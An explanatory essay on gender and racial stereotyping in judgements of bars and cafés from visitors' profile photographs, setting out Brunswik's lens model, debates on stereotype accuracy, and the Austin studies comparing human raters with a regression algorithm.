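# Gender and racial stereotyping in judgements from face photographs, by people and by algorithms

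## What it means to judge a place from the faces of its visitors

Judging a place from the faces of its visitors means guessing what a bar, café or neighbourhood is like from photographs of the people who go there, without seeing the place itself. In one version of the task, a rater gets a survey sheet with 25 profile pictures of people who frequent the same bar and has to say, among other things, how romantic the bar is. Graham and Gosling asked questions of this kind about bars and cafés in Austin, Texas, in *Can the Ambiance of a Place be Determined by the User Profiles* (2011). *Like Partying?* (2015) gave an algorithm the same task.

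The ambiance of a place is its character as people describe it, such as romantic, posh or friendly. In the Austin studies, the ratings also cover the typical visitors and what they do there. A photo-based rating comes from someone who has seen only the visitor photographs, which are the profile pictures on the sheet. An on-the-spot rating comes from someone who went to the bar, and it serves as the standard of accuracy only because no instrument measures how romantic a bar is.

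### Influence, accuracy and fairness

Suppose the rater notices that most of the 25 faces belong to women and calls the bar romantic. We can ask whether the same rater would have answered differently had the faces been men's, whether the bar is romantic according to people who have been there, and whether it is fair to judge a bar or its customers this way. People easily confuse these questions, but answering one does not answer the others.

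A judgement drawn from the gender or race of a face is a stereotyped inference, whether or not it is correct. In ordinary usage, calling something a stereotype usually implies that it is false. In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, the philosopher Beeghly calls this assumption the falsity hypothesis and argues for dropping it. Dropping it is also practical here. If stereotypes had to be false by definition, an experimenter who had shown that race affects people's ratings of a bar could not call the effect stereotyping without first checking whether the ratings were accurate.

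In experiments, stereotypes that influence judgements do not always make them less accurate. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Size and Strength* reports two studies, with 1,032 and 303 participants, in which the race of Asian, Black and White adults affected how large and strong they seemed to raters. The raters still relied mainly on physical features, and in some cases the racial stereotypes made their ratings more accurate at the group level, because the stereotypes matched group differences in nationally representative data. A stereotype can be right about a group's average and still be wrong about the person in the picture. *A room with a cue* (2002) is closer to the case of the bar but reverses the direction of the guess, since observers judged the personality of occupants from their offices or bedrooms. The observers agreed with one another and were somewhat accurate, and stereotypes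 about sex and race accounted for part of both the agreement and the accuracy.

Philosophers disagree about whether an accurate judgement can be unfair. Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, considers someone who assumes a diner will tip badly because of the diner's race. She holds that this wrongs the diner even if the diner does tip badly and the evidence supports the belief, since a world shaped by racism can produce such evidence. On a rival view, a belief wrongs a person only when it is false and diminishes them, so deciding whether a judgement is fair would require checking its accuracy. Fairness also depends on the benchmark used to define bias. If the benchmark is equal treatment, any influence of gender on the romantic rating is a fault, whereas if it is population statistics, only an influence out of line with those statistics is.

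### The lens model

The lens model is a standard way for psychologists to separate influence from accuracy. Egon Brunswik, who studied perception, developed it from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinicians' judgements in 1955 (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025, *Brunswik's Lens Model*).

The idea is that nobody directly perceives what they are judging. The criterion is what the judge is trying to get right, here the on-the-spot rating of how romantic the bar is. The judgement is the photo-based rating. The cues lie between the two like a lens, and can be any measurable features of the photographs, such as smiles, brightness, glasses, gender or race. Cue validity measures how strongly a cue goes with the criterion, and cue use measures how strongly it goes with the judgement. (The literature often calls these "ecological validity" and "cue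 utilization".) Accuracy is the correlation between judgement and criterion, which runs from −1 through 0, for no relation, to 1.

Hammond applied the model to ten psychologists, who each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. He compared their estimates with the patients' results on a standard IQ test and found a median accuracy of 0.47. He also correlated each inkblot score with the patients' measured IQs and with each psychologist's estimates, so he could examine which scores a psychologist relied on and whether those scores were related to IQ.

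The lens model equation breaks accuracy into parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Each side of the lens uses a weighted sum of the same cues, with one set of weights fitted to the criterion and the other to the judge's ratings. The symbols are defined below.

- r is accuracy, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the criterion.
- Re is the predictability of the criterion: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows it.
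- Rs is the consistency of the judge: how closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the judge's own ratings. It falls when the judge answers differently to the same cues, or combines them in a way that a weighted sum cannot express.
- G is the match between the two weighted sums, measured as the correlation between their predictions. It is high when the judge relies on the cues in about the proportions that the criterion calls for.
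- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave over. It rises above zero when, for instance, the judge has picked up something real that is not on the list of cues.

With G = 0.5, Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0, accuracy is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) notes that the second term vanishes when C is zero. That term is usually small anyway. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average C of 0.08, which would raise the accuracy in this example only to about 0.28. Re matters much more because it sets a ceiling on accuracy. If the photographs predict the ambiance at 0.6, no judge who uses a weighted sum of these cues can do better than 0.6, however free of prejudice.

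An invented judge with these values shows where accuracy can be lost. The judge rates how romantic bars are from photographs that contain three cues, which are assumed to be unrelated for simplicity. Accuracy is then the sum of the products in the last column.

| Cue in the visitor photographs | Cue validity | Cue use | Validity × use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of smiling faces | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
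| Brightness | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Share of women | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | | | 0.24 |

The judge relies mostly on the share of women, which in this invented city is unrelated to how romantic a bar is. This does not improve accuracy, and it leaves less weight for the cues that would have helped. An equally consistent judge who ignored gender and weighted smiles and brightness in proportion to their validity would reach an accuracy of 0.48, twice as high.

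Suppose the original judge rates bars in another city, where people on the spot do find bars with more women among their visitors more romantic, with a validity of 0.30. The judge's cue use for gender is still 0.69, but accuracy rises to about 0.45. The inference is now useful, but it is as stereotyped as before. Neither figure bears on whether equal treatment should be the benchmark for fairness.

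Real cues overlap, so it is harder to tell which ones people use than the table suggests. If women smile more than men in profile pictures, a judge who looks only at smiles will still give higher ratings to bars with more women, and the correlation will make it look as if the judge used gender. Smiling is then a proxy cue, meaning a cue other than gender or race that is correlated with one of them, so that using it can have the same effect. *Like Partying?* acknowledges in a footnote that correlations of this sort do not show which cues people actually use. Finding that out requires an experiment that varies the gender of the faces while keeping the smiles the same.

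### Two statistics

Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings agree on the order of things. It replaces each rating with its rank and correlates the ranks, so it does not assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. If people at five bars rank them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and someone working from photos ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, Spearman's rank correlation, the common version, is 0.8. A rater who scores every bar two points too romantic can still get a correlation of 1, because the order is right.

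The intraclass correlation measures agreement between raters. It is roughly the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from differences between the places rather than between the raters. A value near 1 means that raters see the same differences between bars, while a value near 0 means that one rater's view of a bar does not help predict another's. Published values may describe single raters or the average of a panel, and a value of 0.3 for single raters corresponds to about 0.8 for the mean of ten. High agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because raters who share a mistaken stereotype will also agree closely.

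### What an algorithm has learned from

An algorithm can take the judge's place in the lens model. How its judgements compare with people's depends a good deal on its training target, the answers it was trained to give.

The 2015 algorithm was trained to predict ratings made on the spot in the bars and cafés, so the weight it gives each cue tends to reflect cue validity, or how well the cue predicts those ratings. If the share of women is unrelated to how romantic a bar is rated, training will tend to push the weight on that cue towards zero. If the two are related, gender or some proxy for it will gain weight. The survey respondents had no on-the-spot ratings to learn from, and that difference alone may explain the result if they turn out to rely on gender more than the algorithm does.

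The on-the-spot ratings are open to question too. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) defines target variable bias as systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the label that stands in for it in the data. Someone who rates a bar in person sees its customers as well as its decor. If the customers' gender or race influences the rating, an algorithm trained on such ratings will learn the stereotype as though it were a valid cue, and doing so will raise its accuracy score.

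Other algorithms learn from people's impressions of faces. *First Impressions* (2018), a survey of research on "apparent personality", reports that researchers usually average different observers' impressions of a person, and criticises this as a poor reflection of how first impressions work. *Transparent Model of Unabridged Data (TMUD)* (2021) describes a commercial example, in which 21 trained raters in Shanghai scored faces from public LinkedIn pages from 1 to 5 on whether each was "a person who looks like someone in this customer segment". An average above 3 counted as a yes, regardless of what the person bought.

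A model trained on this kind of target learns the raters' cue use. If the raters rely on gender, the model is trained to rely on it too, so a finding that it stereotypes much as people do is little more than a check that the training worked. The model may even stereotype more than the raters. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann describe the old practice of replacing a judge with a formula fitted to the judge's own ratings. The formula applies the judge's habits with perfect consistency, so Rs becomes 1. For the invented judge in the table, this would raise accuracy from 0.24 to 0.30 and cue use for gender from 0.69 to 0.87.

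Vision-language models learn from images together with text, much of it gathered from the web, and can match a picture to a phrase such as "a romantic bar" or answer questions about it. A caption is whatever someone chose to write next to a picture, rather than a visitor's rating of the bar or a rater's impression of a stranger. If "romantic" appears more often beside pictures of women, the model can learn that association even if it doesn't hold for bars or human raters wouldn't share it. Knowing the training target is therefore not enough to predict how such a model's judgements will compare with people's.

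The best-controlled evidence on training targets comes from objects, not faces. In *HumanDec*, Hou (2026) trained four models on the same images, many of them blurred or otherwise degraded, once with the correct labels and once with the labels people had chosen. On held-out kinds of image from the same collection, training on correct labels gave higher accuracy in 22 of 36 comparisons and training on people's choices did in two, with the rest unclear. On images from a separate experiment, where a person had made an error, the models trained on people's choices made the same error 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than those trained on correct labels. The training target therefore has a modest effect on which mistakes a model copies. Training on people's choices did not make these models better at predicting people's answers in general. A web-trained model of the CLIP family, which matches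 images to phrases, predicted people's answers in the separate experiment better than these models did in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive. Hou had adjusted only the CLIP model's level of confidence to human answers.

Later training can also change which cues affect a model's answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied the lens model to language models that had to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers could tell the two kinds of text apart well from the models' internal activity, but the models' own answers did not separate them and often ranked them in reverse. On average, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the answers worse. Models may behave differently with faces. Still, the result suggests that finding a cue in a model's internal activity does not show that the cue affects its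 answers. A vision-language model may encode the gender of all 25 faces on the sheet without gender affecting how romantic it rates the bar.

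## The view that visitors' photographs tell people something true about a place

People choose where to drink partly by who else drinks there. Students who like dancing and retired couples who like quiet will mostly end up in different bars, so the customers of each bar will look somewhat alike. People also choose their online pictures, and someone who wants to seem fun-loving can pick a photograph from a party. If the same tastes guide both choices, visitors' photographs give raters real evidence about a bar's ambiance.

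In *Venues in Social Media*, Benkhedda, Santani and Gatica-Perez take it as known that people choose venues where they will find others of a similar social background. They expect to find younger people in a trendy place and think older people are more likely to be found in a conservative one. If customers also sort themselves by gender or race, then visitors' gender and race have some validity as cues to what a place is like, and a stereotyped inference from them can be correct.

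The best evidence that the pictures people choose reveal their tastes comes from a study of brands. In *We Look Like What We Like*, Hartmann, Schönmüller and colleagues matched 122,161 Twitter profile pictures to the brands their owners followed. Software reduced each picture to 27 characteristics, such as head position, smiling, glasses, make-up, and estimated age and gender. For each of 3,426 pairs of rival brands, a classifier then predicted which of the two a person followed. It was right 57.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only age and gender, it was right 55.4% of the time, so those two characteristics were enough to give most of the improvement over guessing. Even so, the classifier's measure of importance ranked head position above both, and gender only fifteenth. A second analysis, which discards uninformative characteristics, kept gender more often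 than any other.

The 27 characteristics do not include race, but some may be proxies for it. Among the brands that were easiest to predict in their categories, *Ebony*, a magazine for Black American readers, had the highest accuracy, at 71% among women and 70% among men. Hair colour and image exposure are plausible proxies here, though Hartmann and colleagues did not test this.

An accuracy of 57.7% is poor for a single face, but a rater in Austin saw 25. If a rater matched each face to the right one of two bars 57.7% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of the matches would be right about 78% of the time. At 55.4%, the figure for age and gender alone, the majority would be right about 71% of the time. Real customers are more mixed than this calculation assumes, but it shows how many faces together can be informative even when each one alone reveals little.

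People may not be able to use this information, since they have only their expectations, while the classifier had up to 400 labelled pictures to learn from for each pair of brands. In a pilot study by Hartmann and colleagues, 71.8% of 181 participants correctly said whether the first of two actors from Apple's "Get a Mac" advertisements preferred a Mac or a PC, but the advertisers had chosen the actors to look like a Mac user and a PC user. For real followers of Apple and Microsoft, the classifier was only 58.2% accurate.

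### Ratings of 49 bars and cafés in Austin

Graham and Gosling took 49 bars and cafés from Foursquare, a social network on which people announce where they are, and randomly selected 25 people who frequented each one. (Their abstract gives 25 bars and 24 cafés, while *Like Partying?*, which uses the same data, gives 24 bars and 25 cafés.) Ten judges who saw only these people's profile pictures rated every place on 72 qualities. These covered the ambiance (such as loud or creepy), the typical visitor's personality (such as extraverted), and what visitors were likely to do there (such as dancing).

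Ten other observers then visited the places during business hours, in two groups of five at different times, and rated them on the same qualities. Using observers who had not rated the photographs was sensible, because having seen the pictures might have influenced how they rated the bar itself.

The table gives the average intraclass correlations within each panel.

| Qualities rated | Agreement from visitor photographs | Agreement on the spot |
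|---|---|---|
| Ambiance | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Visitors' personality | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Visitors' activities | 0.33 | 0.62 |

Judges who saw only photographs agreed with each other about the visitors' personality almost as well as observers on the spot did. Their agreement on ambiance and activities was about half as strong as the observers'. This is consistent with faces suggesting more about people than about the places they visit.

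Graham and Gosling call the agreement among the photo judges considerable, but its strength depends on whether 0.32 describes a single judge or the average of all ten. *Loud and Trendy*, a later study of ambiance by Santani and Gatica-Perez, lists the on-the-spot values for 13 of the qualities as panel averages. If 0.32 is also a panel average, the figure for a single judge is below 0.05, and one person's impression of a bar's ambiance from the photographs was nearly useless for predicting another's.

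The difference also affects how accurate the photo-based ratings could be, because unreliable ratings cannot correlate strongly with anything. If the two panels' errors are unrelated, the highest correlation to expect between their ratings is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For a typical ambiance quality, with panel reliabilities of 0.32 and 0.69, that is √(0.32 × 0.69), or about 0.47. For personality it is about 0.74. If the published figures describe single judges instead, the maximum for ambiance rises to about 0.89.

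Graham and Gosling correlated the two sets of ratings, found "surprisingly strong convergence" and concluded that the photographs conveyed valid information about the places. The judges learned a lot about some qualities from the photographs and nothing about at least one. In *Like Partying?*, the accuracy of people's photo-based ratings ranges from −0.02 to 0.78 across 18 groups of qualities. With only 49 places, these figures are imprecise, and a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about 0.25 and 0.69. Even so, the range is too wide to be due to chance alone.

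### Are stereotypes accurate?

Someone who judged the photographs by gender and race could have reached such results if the stereotypes were accurate. The social psychologist Lee Jussim has argued for years that many are. *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* (2015), which he wrote with Jarret Crawford and Rachel Rubinstein, cites studies that compare beliefs about groups with data. Researchers ask people, for instance, what percentage of a group has finished high school, and check the answers against the census. For ethnic and gender stereotypes the correlations often exceed 0.5, which is large by the standards of social psychology. Jussim also argues that people mostly set a stereotype aside once they know something useful about the individual, and that an accurate stereotype improves their guess when they know little else, which is the situation of someone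 who has seen 25 photographs but not the bar.

Jussim and his colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as beliefs about which nations are conscientious and other beliefs about national character, which match personality questionnaires poorly. The evidence is also limited when applied to bars, because researchers can only test stereotypes for which they have data, and beliefs about schooling may not be typical of beliefs about who is creepy or fun. Someone judging a bar from its visitors' photographs also needs correct beliefs about bars with many women or many Black customers, not just about women or Black people in general. Census figures on schooling don't measure what those bars are like.

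Alexander Todorov, a psychologist who studies first impressions, is much more sceptical about judgements from faces. He and Christopher Olivola analysed more than a million guesses that website users had made about strangers from their photographs (*Fooled by First Impressions?*, 2010). The users would generally have done better to ignore the photographs and always give the answer that was true of most people. He and Jenny Porter later showed participants several photographs of each person (*Misleading First Impressions*, 2014). Impressions of the same person varied from photograph to photograph about as much as impressions of different people did, or more. This suggests that judgements of someone's character depend a good deal on which photograph people see.

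*Personality Judgments Based on Physical Appearance* (2009), by Laura Naumann, Gosling and two colleagues, helps to reconcile the two positions. Observers judged ten traits from full-body photographs, and the researchers compared these judgements with reports from the people pictured and their acquaintances. Observers were accurate about only three traits, including extraversion, when everyone had to hold the same pose and a neutral expression, but about almost all ten when people could pose as they liked. Clothing, posture and expression were among the informative cues.

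So accuracy varies by trait, and much of it comes from grooming, pose and the choice of picture. This is a serious objection to the claim that facial structure reveals character. It does little damage to the view that visitors' photographs are informative, because that view finds the information in how people choose to appear. But it weakens the defence of stereotyping. If a party pose or a pair of glasses accounts for most of a judge's accuracy, the judge can be accurate without using gender or race, and the accuracy of the Austin judges is no evidence that their stereotypes were correct.

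### The visiting raters saw the customers too

All of this assumes that the on-the-spot ratings are accurate. But the visiting observers went during business hours and rated the personality of the typical visitor, so they could presumably see customers. If the observers shared the photo judges' stereotypes, the two panels could agree because they made the same mistake.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Assume that the share of women among a bar's customers is unrelated to how romantic the bar really is, and that the two panels have no other errors in common. The correlation between their ratings is then

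r = a·b + c·d

- a is the correlation of the photo-based ratings with the share of women.
- b is the correlation of the on-the-spot ratings with the share of women.
- c is the correlation of the photo-based ratings with how romantic the bar really is.
- d is the correlation of the on-the-spot ratings with how romantic the bar really is.

If both panels lean heavily on gender (a = b = 0.6), and the visitors are good judges of the bar (d = 0.7) but the photo judges are poor ones (c = 0.2), the measured accuracy of the photo-based ratings is 0.36 + 0.14 = 0.50. Their true accuracy is 0.20. If neither panel could tell anything about how romantic the bar is, c and d would both be zero and the measured accuracy would still be 0.36. A larger panel would not help, since averaging removes the quirks of individual raters and keeps whatever they have in common. In the terms of the lens model, the share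 of women would appear to have cue validity when there was only cue use, by both panels.

One could object that how romantic a bar is depends entirely on how it strikes the people who go there. If ambiance is the character of a place as people describe it, and they describe bars full of women as romantic, then those bars are romantic, and a judge who predicts this from visitors' photographs is right. I find no easy answer to this objection in the case of romance.

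The objection is weaker for other qualities. A sound meter can measure how loud a bar is, and a questionnaire can measure how extraverted its customers are. The photo judges also agreed most about personality, where both panels were doing much the same thing, looking at strangers and guessing what they were like. Agreement between the panels is therefore poor evidence that the customers would recognise themselves in the description.

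Even if a shared stereotype produced the correlation, the profile pictures must at least have given a fair idea of who goes where. The 25 people on the sheet were a random selection of those who frequented the place, while the visitors saw whoever happened to be there. The two panels could therefore share a mistake about bars with many women only if the bars with many women in the photographs also had many women in the room.

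There is some indirect evidence that seeing other customers affects how people respond to a venue. Tulane University's *Study shows human presence in venue photos can turn off viewers* (2023) describes research by Zoe Lu, Suyeon Jung and Joann Peck on venues where the experience is tied to the viewer's sense of identity. Including another person in a photograph of such a venue could make viewers like it less. The finding concerns liking rather than ratings of ambiance, and the presence of a person rather than that person's gender or race. Still, it makes it harder to assume that the Austin observers' judgements of the bars were unaffected by the customers.

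### Judging the room without the faces

One way to keep faces out of the standard is to have people rate pictures of the room. Santani and Gatica-Perez did this with 300 popular cafés, restaurants and bars on Foursquare, 50 each in Barcelona, Mexico City, New York, Paris, Seattle and Singapore. They chose three photographs of each place that showed the interior clearly, avoided identifiable faces as far as they could, and left out pictures showing the venue's name. Ten online workers rated each place, without knowing which city it was in, on 13 of the qualities on which the Austin raters had agreed best.

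The workers agreed with each other about as much as the Austin observers who had gone to the places in person. The figures below are for panels of ten.

| Quality | Agreement from photographs of the room, six cities | Agreement on the spot, Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Romantic | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Loud | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Trendy | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Creepy | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Off the beaten path | 0.58 | 0.73 |

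The low figure for "creepy" may reflect the choice of places more than any difficulty in judging them. Popular venues are rarely creepy, and almost all of these scored near the bottom of the scale, which left little difference between them for raters to agree on. The two columns also come from different cities and use different rating scales, so small gaps between them mean little.

People can therefore agree on how romantic or formal a place is with few cues from its customers' faces. Some of the photographs included visitors, so the workers may have picked up something about the crowd. But the result suggests that on-the-spot agreement about ambiance need not come mainly from stereotypes about the customers.

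In a separate task, Santani and Gatica-Perez asked workers to rank five pictures of each place by how much they revealed about its ambiance. Two showed views of the room, and three were chosen at random from the place's Foursquare page, where most pictures showed food or people. By majority vote, the views of the room took one of the top two ranks 91.7% of the time. Workers evidently found these views more informative, although the task mixed pictures of people with pictures of food and did not include profile pictures.

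Neither task measured accuracy. The workers agreed closely on how loud the places were from photographs alone, but nobody compared their answers with the actual noise levels. A stronger test of the Austin result would have one panel rate the bars from visitors' photographs and another rate them from pictures of the empty rooms, then check the measurable qualities with a sound meter or a customer questionnaire. If the ratings from visitors' photographs matched these other results, shared stereotypes about the faces would no longer be a likely explanation.

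## The view that people stereotype by gender and race where an algorithm does not

*Like Partying?* argues, roughly, that visitors' photographs can be informative even if people misread some of what is in them. For this paper, Miriam Redi of Yahoo Labs and Daniele Quercia of the University of Cambridge joined Graham and Gosling to study the 49 bars and cafés in Austin again. Graham and Gosling had already compared the photo-based ratings with the on-the-spot ratings, but they had not examined which features of the photographs influenced people's guesses. The four researchers used software to measure those features and checked which ones correlated with each set of ratings. They also trained an algorithm to predict the on-the-spot ratings from the same profile pictures.

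People and the algorithm were each more accurate on about half of the qualities, and they used partly different cues. People, unlike the algorithm, seemed to judge some places by the gender and race of the faces. Redi and colleagues also had a practical interest in the result, because sites such as Foursquare and Yelp were recommending places from written reviews and numerical ratings and made little use of the profile pictures they held.

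### From 72 qualities to 18

Many of the 72 qualities in the Austin ratings overlap. Someone who calls a bar luxurious will probably call it upscale too. Redi and colleagues therefore began with k-means clustering, which sorts items by similarity into a chosen number of groups. They tried six numbers of groups, from 5 to 30, and compared the results using the silhouette, a measure of how much closer items are to their own group than to the nearest other one. The best result had 25 groups.

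Some of these groups were odd. For instance, "trendy" and "stylish" were in different groups. The researchers gave ten participants a sheet with all 25 groups and asked them to label each one, move any terms that made this difficult, and underline the term that best represented the group. Their answers reduced the number of groups to 18.

The labels describe their groups loosely. The "social" group covers hanging out, meeting new people and watching people, and its most representative term was "drink/eat". The most representative term was "dating" for "romantic", "cheerful" for "friendly" and "trendy" for "middle-class". The "pick-up" group also includes "meat market". A link between a cue and romantic places is therefore largely a link between that cue and places that seemed good for a date.

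The researchers formed the groups from the photo-based ratings, but the on-the-spot ratings gave similar results. The 18 qualities were also related to one another similarly in both sets, so it made sense to use one list for both.

### Turning 25 photographs into 129 numbers

Most image software at the time identified the objects in a picture, which was of little use here because the main object was nearly always supposed to be a face. Redi and colleagues instead measured how people had photographed and presented themselves, and who they appeared to be. Their 64 features per photograph fall into five groups.

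| Family | Features | Reason for including them |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | Sharpness, focus, camera shake, brightness, saturation, contrast, symmetry, level of detail, circular shapes | Earlier research linked them to beauty, creativity or emotion |
| Colour | Main colours of the picture, and the hues of the eyes, nose and mouth | People associate colours with moods and ideas, such as red with excitement and blue with trust |
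| Emotion | Smiling, and how likely the face is to be angry, disgusted, happy, neutral or sad | Viewers readily draw social information from expressions |
| Demographics | Estimated age, gender and race (white, Black or Asian) | People tend to gather with others of a similar background |
| Self-presentation | Reading glasses, sunglasses, whether a face is visible, its position and tilt, close-ups, uniqueness | How people present themselves may be related to what they like |

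Uniqueness is how much a picture differs from the average profile picture. The researchers based some of the aesthetic features on the mathematician George Birkhoff's 1933 proposal that an object's beauty depends on the ratio of its order to its complexity. They estimated order from regularities in the image, and complexity partly from how many separate regions software could divide the image into.

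A commercial program called Face++ located the faces and estimated age, gender and race. It found no face in 47% of the pictures. The researchers recorded this as a separate feature and treated all features that require a face as missing for those pictures.

The ratings describe places, so the researchers had to combine the 25 photographs from each one. For every feature they took the average and the standard deviation, which measures how much the pictures differ. If 5 of 25 visitors wear glasses, the average is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.40; if all 25 wear them, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0. The standard deviation can distinguish places that have the same average. For example, a café full of 40-year-olds and a café shared by students and pensioners may have the same average age, but the ages vary much more in the second. Graham and Gosling had already suggested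 that observers do more than average their impressions of individuals, and that a very varied group will strike them as diverse.

The researchers had 129 numbers for each place, two for each of 64 features and one for the number of faces found among the 25 pictures.

### What went with people's ratings

To see what people may have relied on, Redi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each of the 129 numbers and each of the 18 photo-based ratings. In the lens model, these 2,322 correlations measure cue use. The researchers focused on those that were statistically significant at the 5% level, the usual threshold for treating a single correlation as more than chance.

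Brightness was the most important aesthetic cue. People gave higher ratings for friendly, open-minded, romantic and party places when visitors' eyes, noses and mouths were brighter in the photographs, with correlations above 0.4. They associated faces in darker lighting with cramped places. Smiling had a correlation of 0.57 with friendliness and was also associated with posh places and attractive visitors. People expected visitors to strange places not to smile.

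People linked green with calm places, as one might guess, and Redi and colleagues took this as a sign that their method was working. Pink went with posh places, and yellow with creative and strange ones. Glasses suggested reading and relaxing, and a lack of glasses suggested a pretentious place.

People's ratings also varied with the gender and race of the faces. The more women there were in the photographs, the higher people rated a place for pick-ups, parties, romance and attractive visitors. They also tended to think it more middle-class and open-minded. They associated Asian faces with "social" places and white faces with romantic ones. They also associated older visitors with reading, but not with pick-ups.

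The strongest cues for a romantic place were bright noses, mouths and eyes, along with women and white faces. So even in this case, where gender and race both seem to have contributed, people's idea of a romantic bar also included other features.

### Training the algorithm on the places

The algorithm was a regression, a formula that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Redi and colleagues fitted it to the on-the-spot ratings, without using the guesses of the people who had seen only photographs.

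With 129 features and only 49 places, a regression can overfit, meaning that it fits the data almost perfectly but is useless for predicting places outside the data. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten observations per feature, which allows about five features for 49 places. The researchers therefore used the five features most strongly correlated with the quality they wanted to predict.

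They tested the regression by leaving out one place at a time. To predict how romantic a particular café was, they fitted the weights on the other 48 places and applied those weights to the café's own photographs. They repeated this for every bar and café, which let them test on each place while still training on nearly all the data.

The researchers report prediction errors of about a tenth or less on a scale from 0 to 1, except for party places, where the error was 12%. The errors for friendly and social places were close to zero. Their explanation is that photographs from such places resemble one another and differ from those taken by visitors to other kinds of place. The pictures from party places were more varied.

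### What went with the on-the-spot ratings

Redi and colleagues then repeated the 2,322 correlations with the on-the-spot ratings in place of people's guesses. In the lens model, these correlations measure cue validity, and the strongest indicate which cues the algorithm could use.

Some matched people's expectations. Visitors of cramped places did have darker pictures, those of strange places smiled less, and those of relaxing places wore glasses more often. Many others would have been hard to guess:

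- Romantic places went with red in the photographs, and social places with the colour white.
- Visitors of friendly places were more likely to wear sunglasses and to tilt their heads.
- Circular shapes were more common in pictures from open-minded, blue-collar and strange places and less common in those from posh ones.
- Visitors of blue-collar places had less blue in their pictures, and those of posh places less black.
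- Faces were centred in pictures from traditional places, while creative and pretentious places had more close-ups.

Photo quality was also informative. Visitors of relaxing and creative places tended to have good photos, while visitors of party, friendly and open-minded places had consistently poorer ones. This is at least plausible, since people may take some of these photos at parties, in bad light and with an unsteady hand.

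The demographic cues here were mainly about age. Older visitors were more common in calm and relaxing places and less common in party and blue-collar ones. Gender played a smaller part. Places with attractive visitors, for example, had a balanced mix of men and women. The researchers report no link with race. The algorithm could have used either gender or race, because its inputs included estimates of both.

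### Who was more accurate

Accuracy here is the rank correlation with the on-the-spot ratings. The table gives it for seven of the 18 qualities, with some of the leading cues on each side.

| Quality | People | Algorithm | Cues that went with people's ratings | Cues available to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | −0.02 | 0.42 | Smiles, bright faces | Sunglasses |
| Social | 0.15 | 0.30 | Asian faces, racial mix | The colour white, varied brightness |
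| Romantic | 0.15 | 0.29 | Bright faces, women, white faces | Red, colours of the eyes and nose |
| Posh | 0.15 | 0.30 | Smiles, pink | Little black, few circles, varied face position |
| Blue-collar | 0.10 | 0.41 | Little purple | Little blue, circles |
| Open-minded | 0.50 | 0.18 | Bright faces | Circles, no glasses |
| Reading | 0.78 | 0.59 | Glasses, older visitors | Glasses, older visitors, yellow |

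Of the 18 qualities, the algorithm was more accurate on nine and people on eight, with a tie at 0.45 for relaxing places. Average accuracy was also close, at 0.37 for people and 0.40 for the algorithm. But people's accuracy varied much more from quality to quality than the algorithm's, which stayed between 0.18 and 0.59.

Redi and colleagues suggest that the algorithm did better on well-defined qualities such as posh and friendly, and people on more complex ones such as creative and open-minded. The distinction is hard to apply without knowing the results. "Friendly", for example, is not obviously better defined than "reading", on which people had their highest score.

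The widest gap has no obvious connection with gender or race. People strongly associated smiling with friendly places, yet their ratings of friendliness were unrelated to what observers found at the places themselves. Their mistake is understandable, since a smile is a sign of friendliness in person. But most people smile for photographs, presumably including those who go to unfriendly bars. Few people would think of using sunglasses as a cue.

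People were about half as accurate as the algorithm on social and romantic places, and gender and race were among the main cues they used for those places. Redi and colleagues describe the judgement of social places from Asian faces as "race profiling".

### Stereotyping "only at times"

Redi and colleagues conclude cautiously that people, unlike the algorithm, "may be engaging in gender and racial stereotyping", and add that this might happen only some of the time. They write "may" because they measured correlations and could not observe what the respondents were thinking. They add the second qualification because gender and race were among the leading cues for only some of the 18 qualities.

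The researchers use "stereotyping" more broadly than this when they discuss accuracy. They also count expecting older people with reading glasses at a quiet café as a stereotype, which the on-the-spot ratings supported. The algorithm made the same association. It also agreed with people in associating smiling faces with attractive visitors, dark pictures with cramped places and yellow with strange places. The researchers conclude that apparent stereotyping sometimes matches the statistics and is sometimes "unfounded", and they give race and gender as examples of the unfounded kind.

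The charge of stereotyping is better supported for some qualities than for others. It is clearest for romantic and social places, since people judged both qualities inaccurately and the algorithm did better with other cues. But people also gave places with more women higher ratings for parties and pick-ups, and they judged both of these more accurately than the algorithm (0.58 against 0.44 for parties and 0.43 against 0.34 for pick-ups). Other cues, such as the lack of glasses, may explain their accuracy, but there is less reason to call their use of gender a mistake in these two cases.

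People and the algorithm differ because they learned from different things. According to Redi and colleagues, people relied on emotional associations with colours in expected ways, while the algorithm relied on objective features such as basic rules of composition. Someone who grew up with pink as the colour of luxury, or with films in which romance happens to white couples, brings those associations to the survey, whereas the regression started with no associations with pink or with women.

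The regression also learned from on-the-spot ratings, which the respondents did not have. Showing people some of these ratings first might have made the comparison fairer, but it would have tested something different, because the aim was to find out what people assume when they have only the faces.

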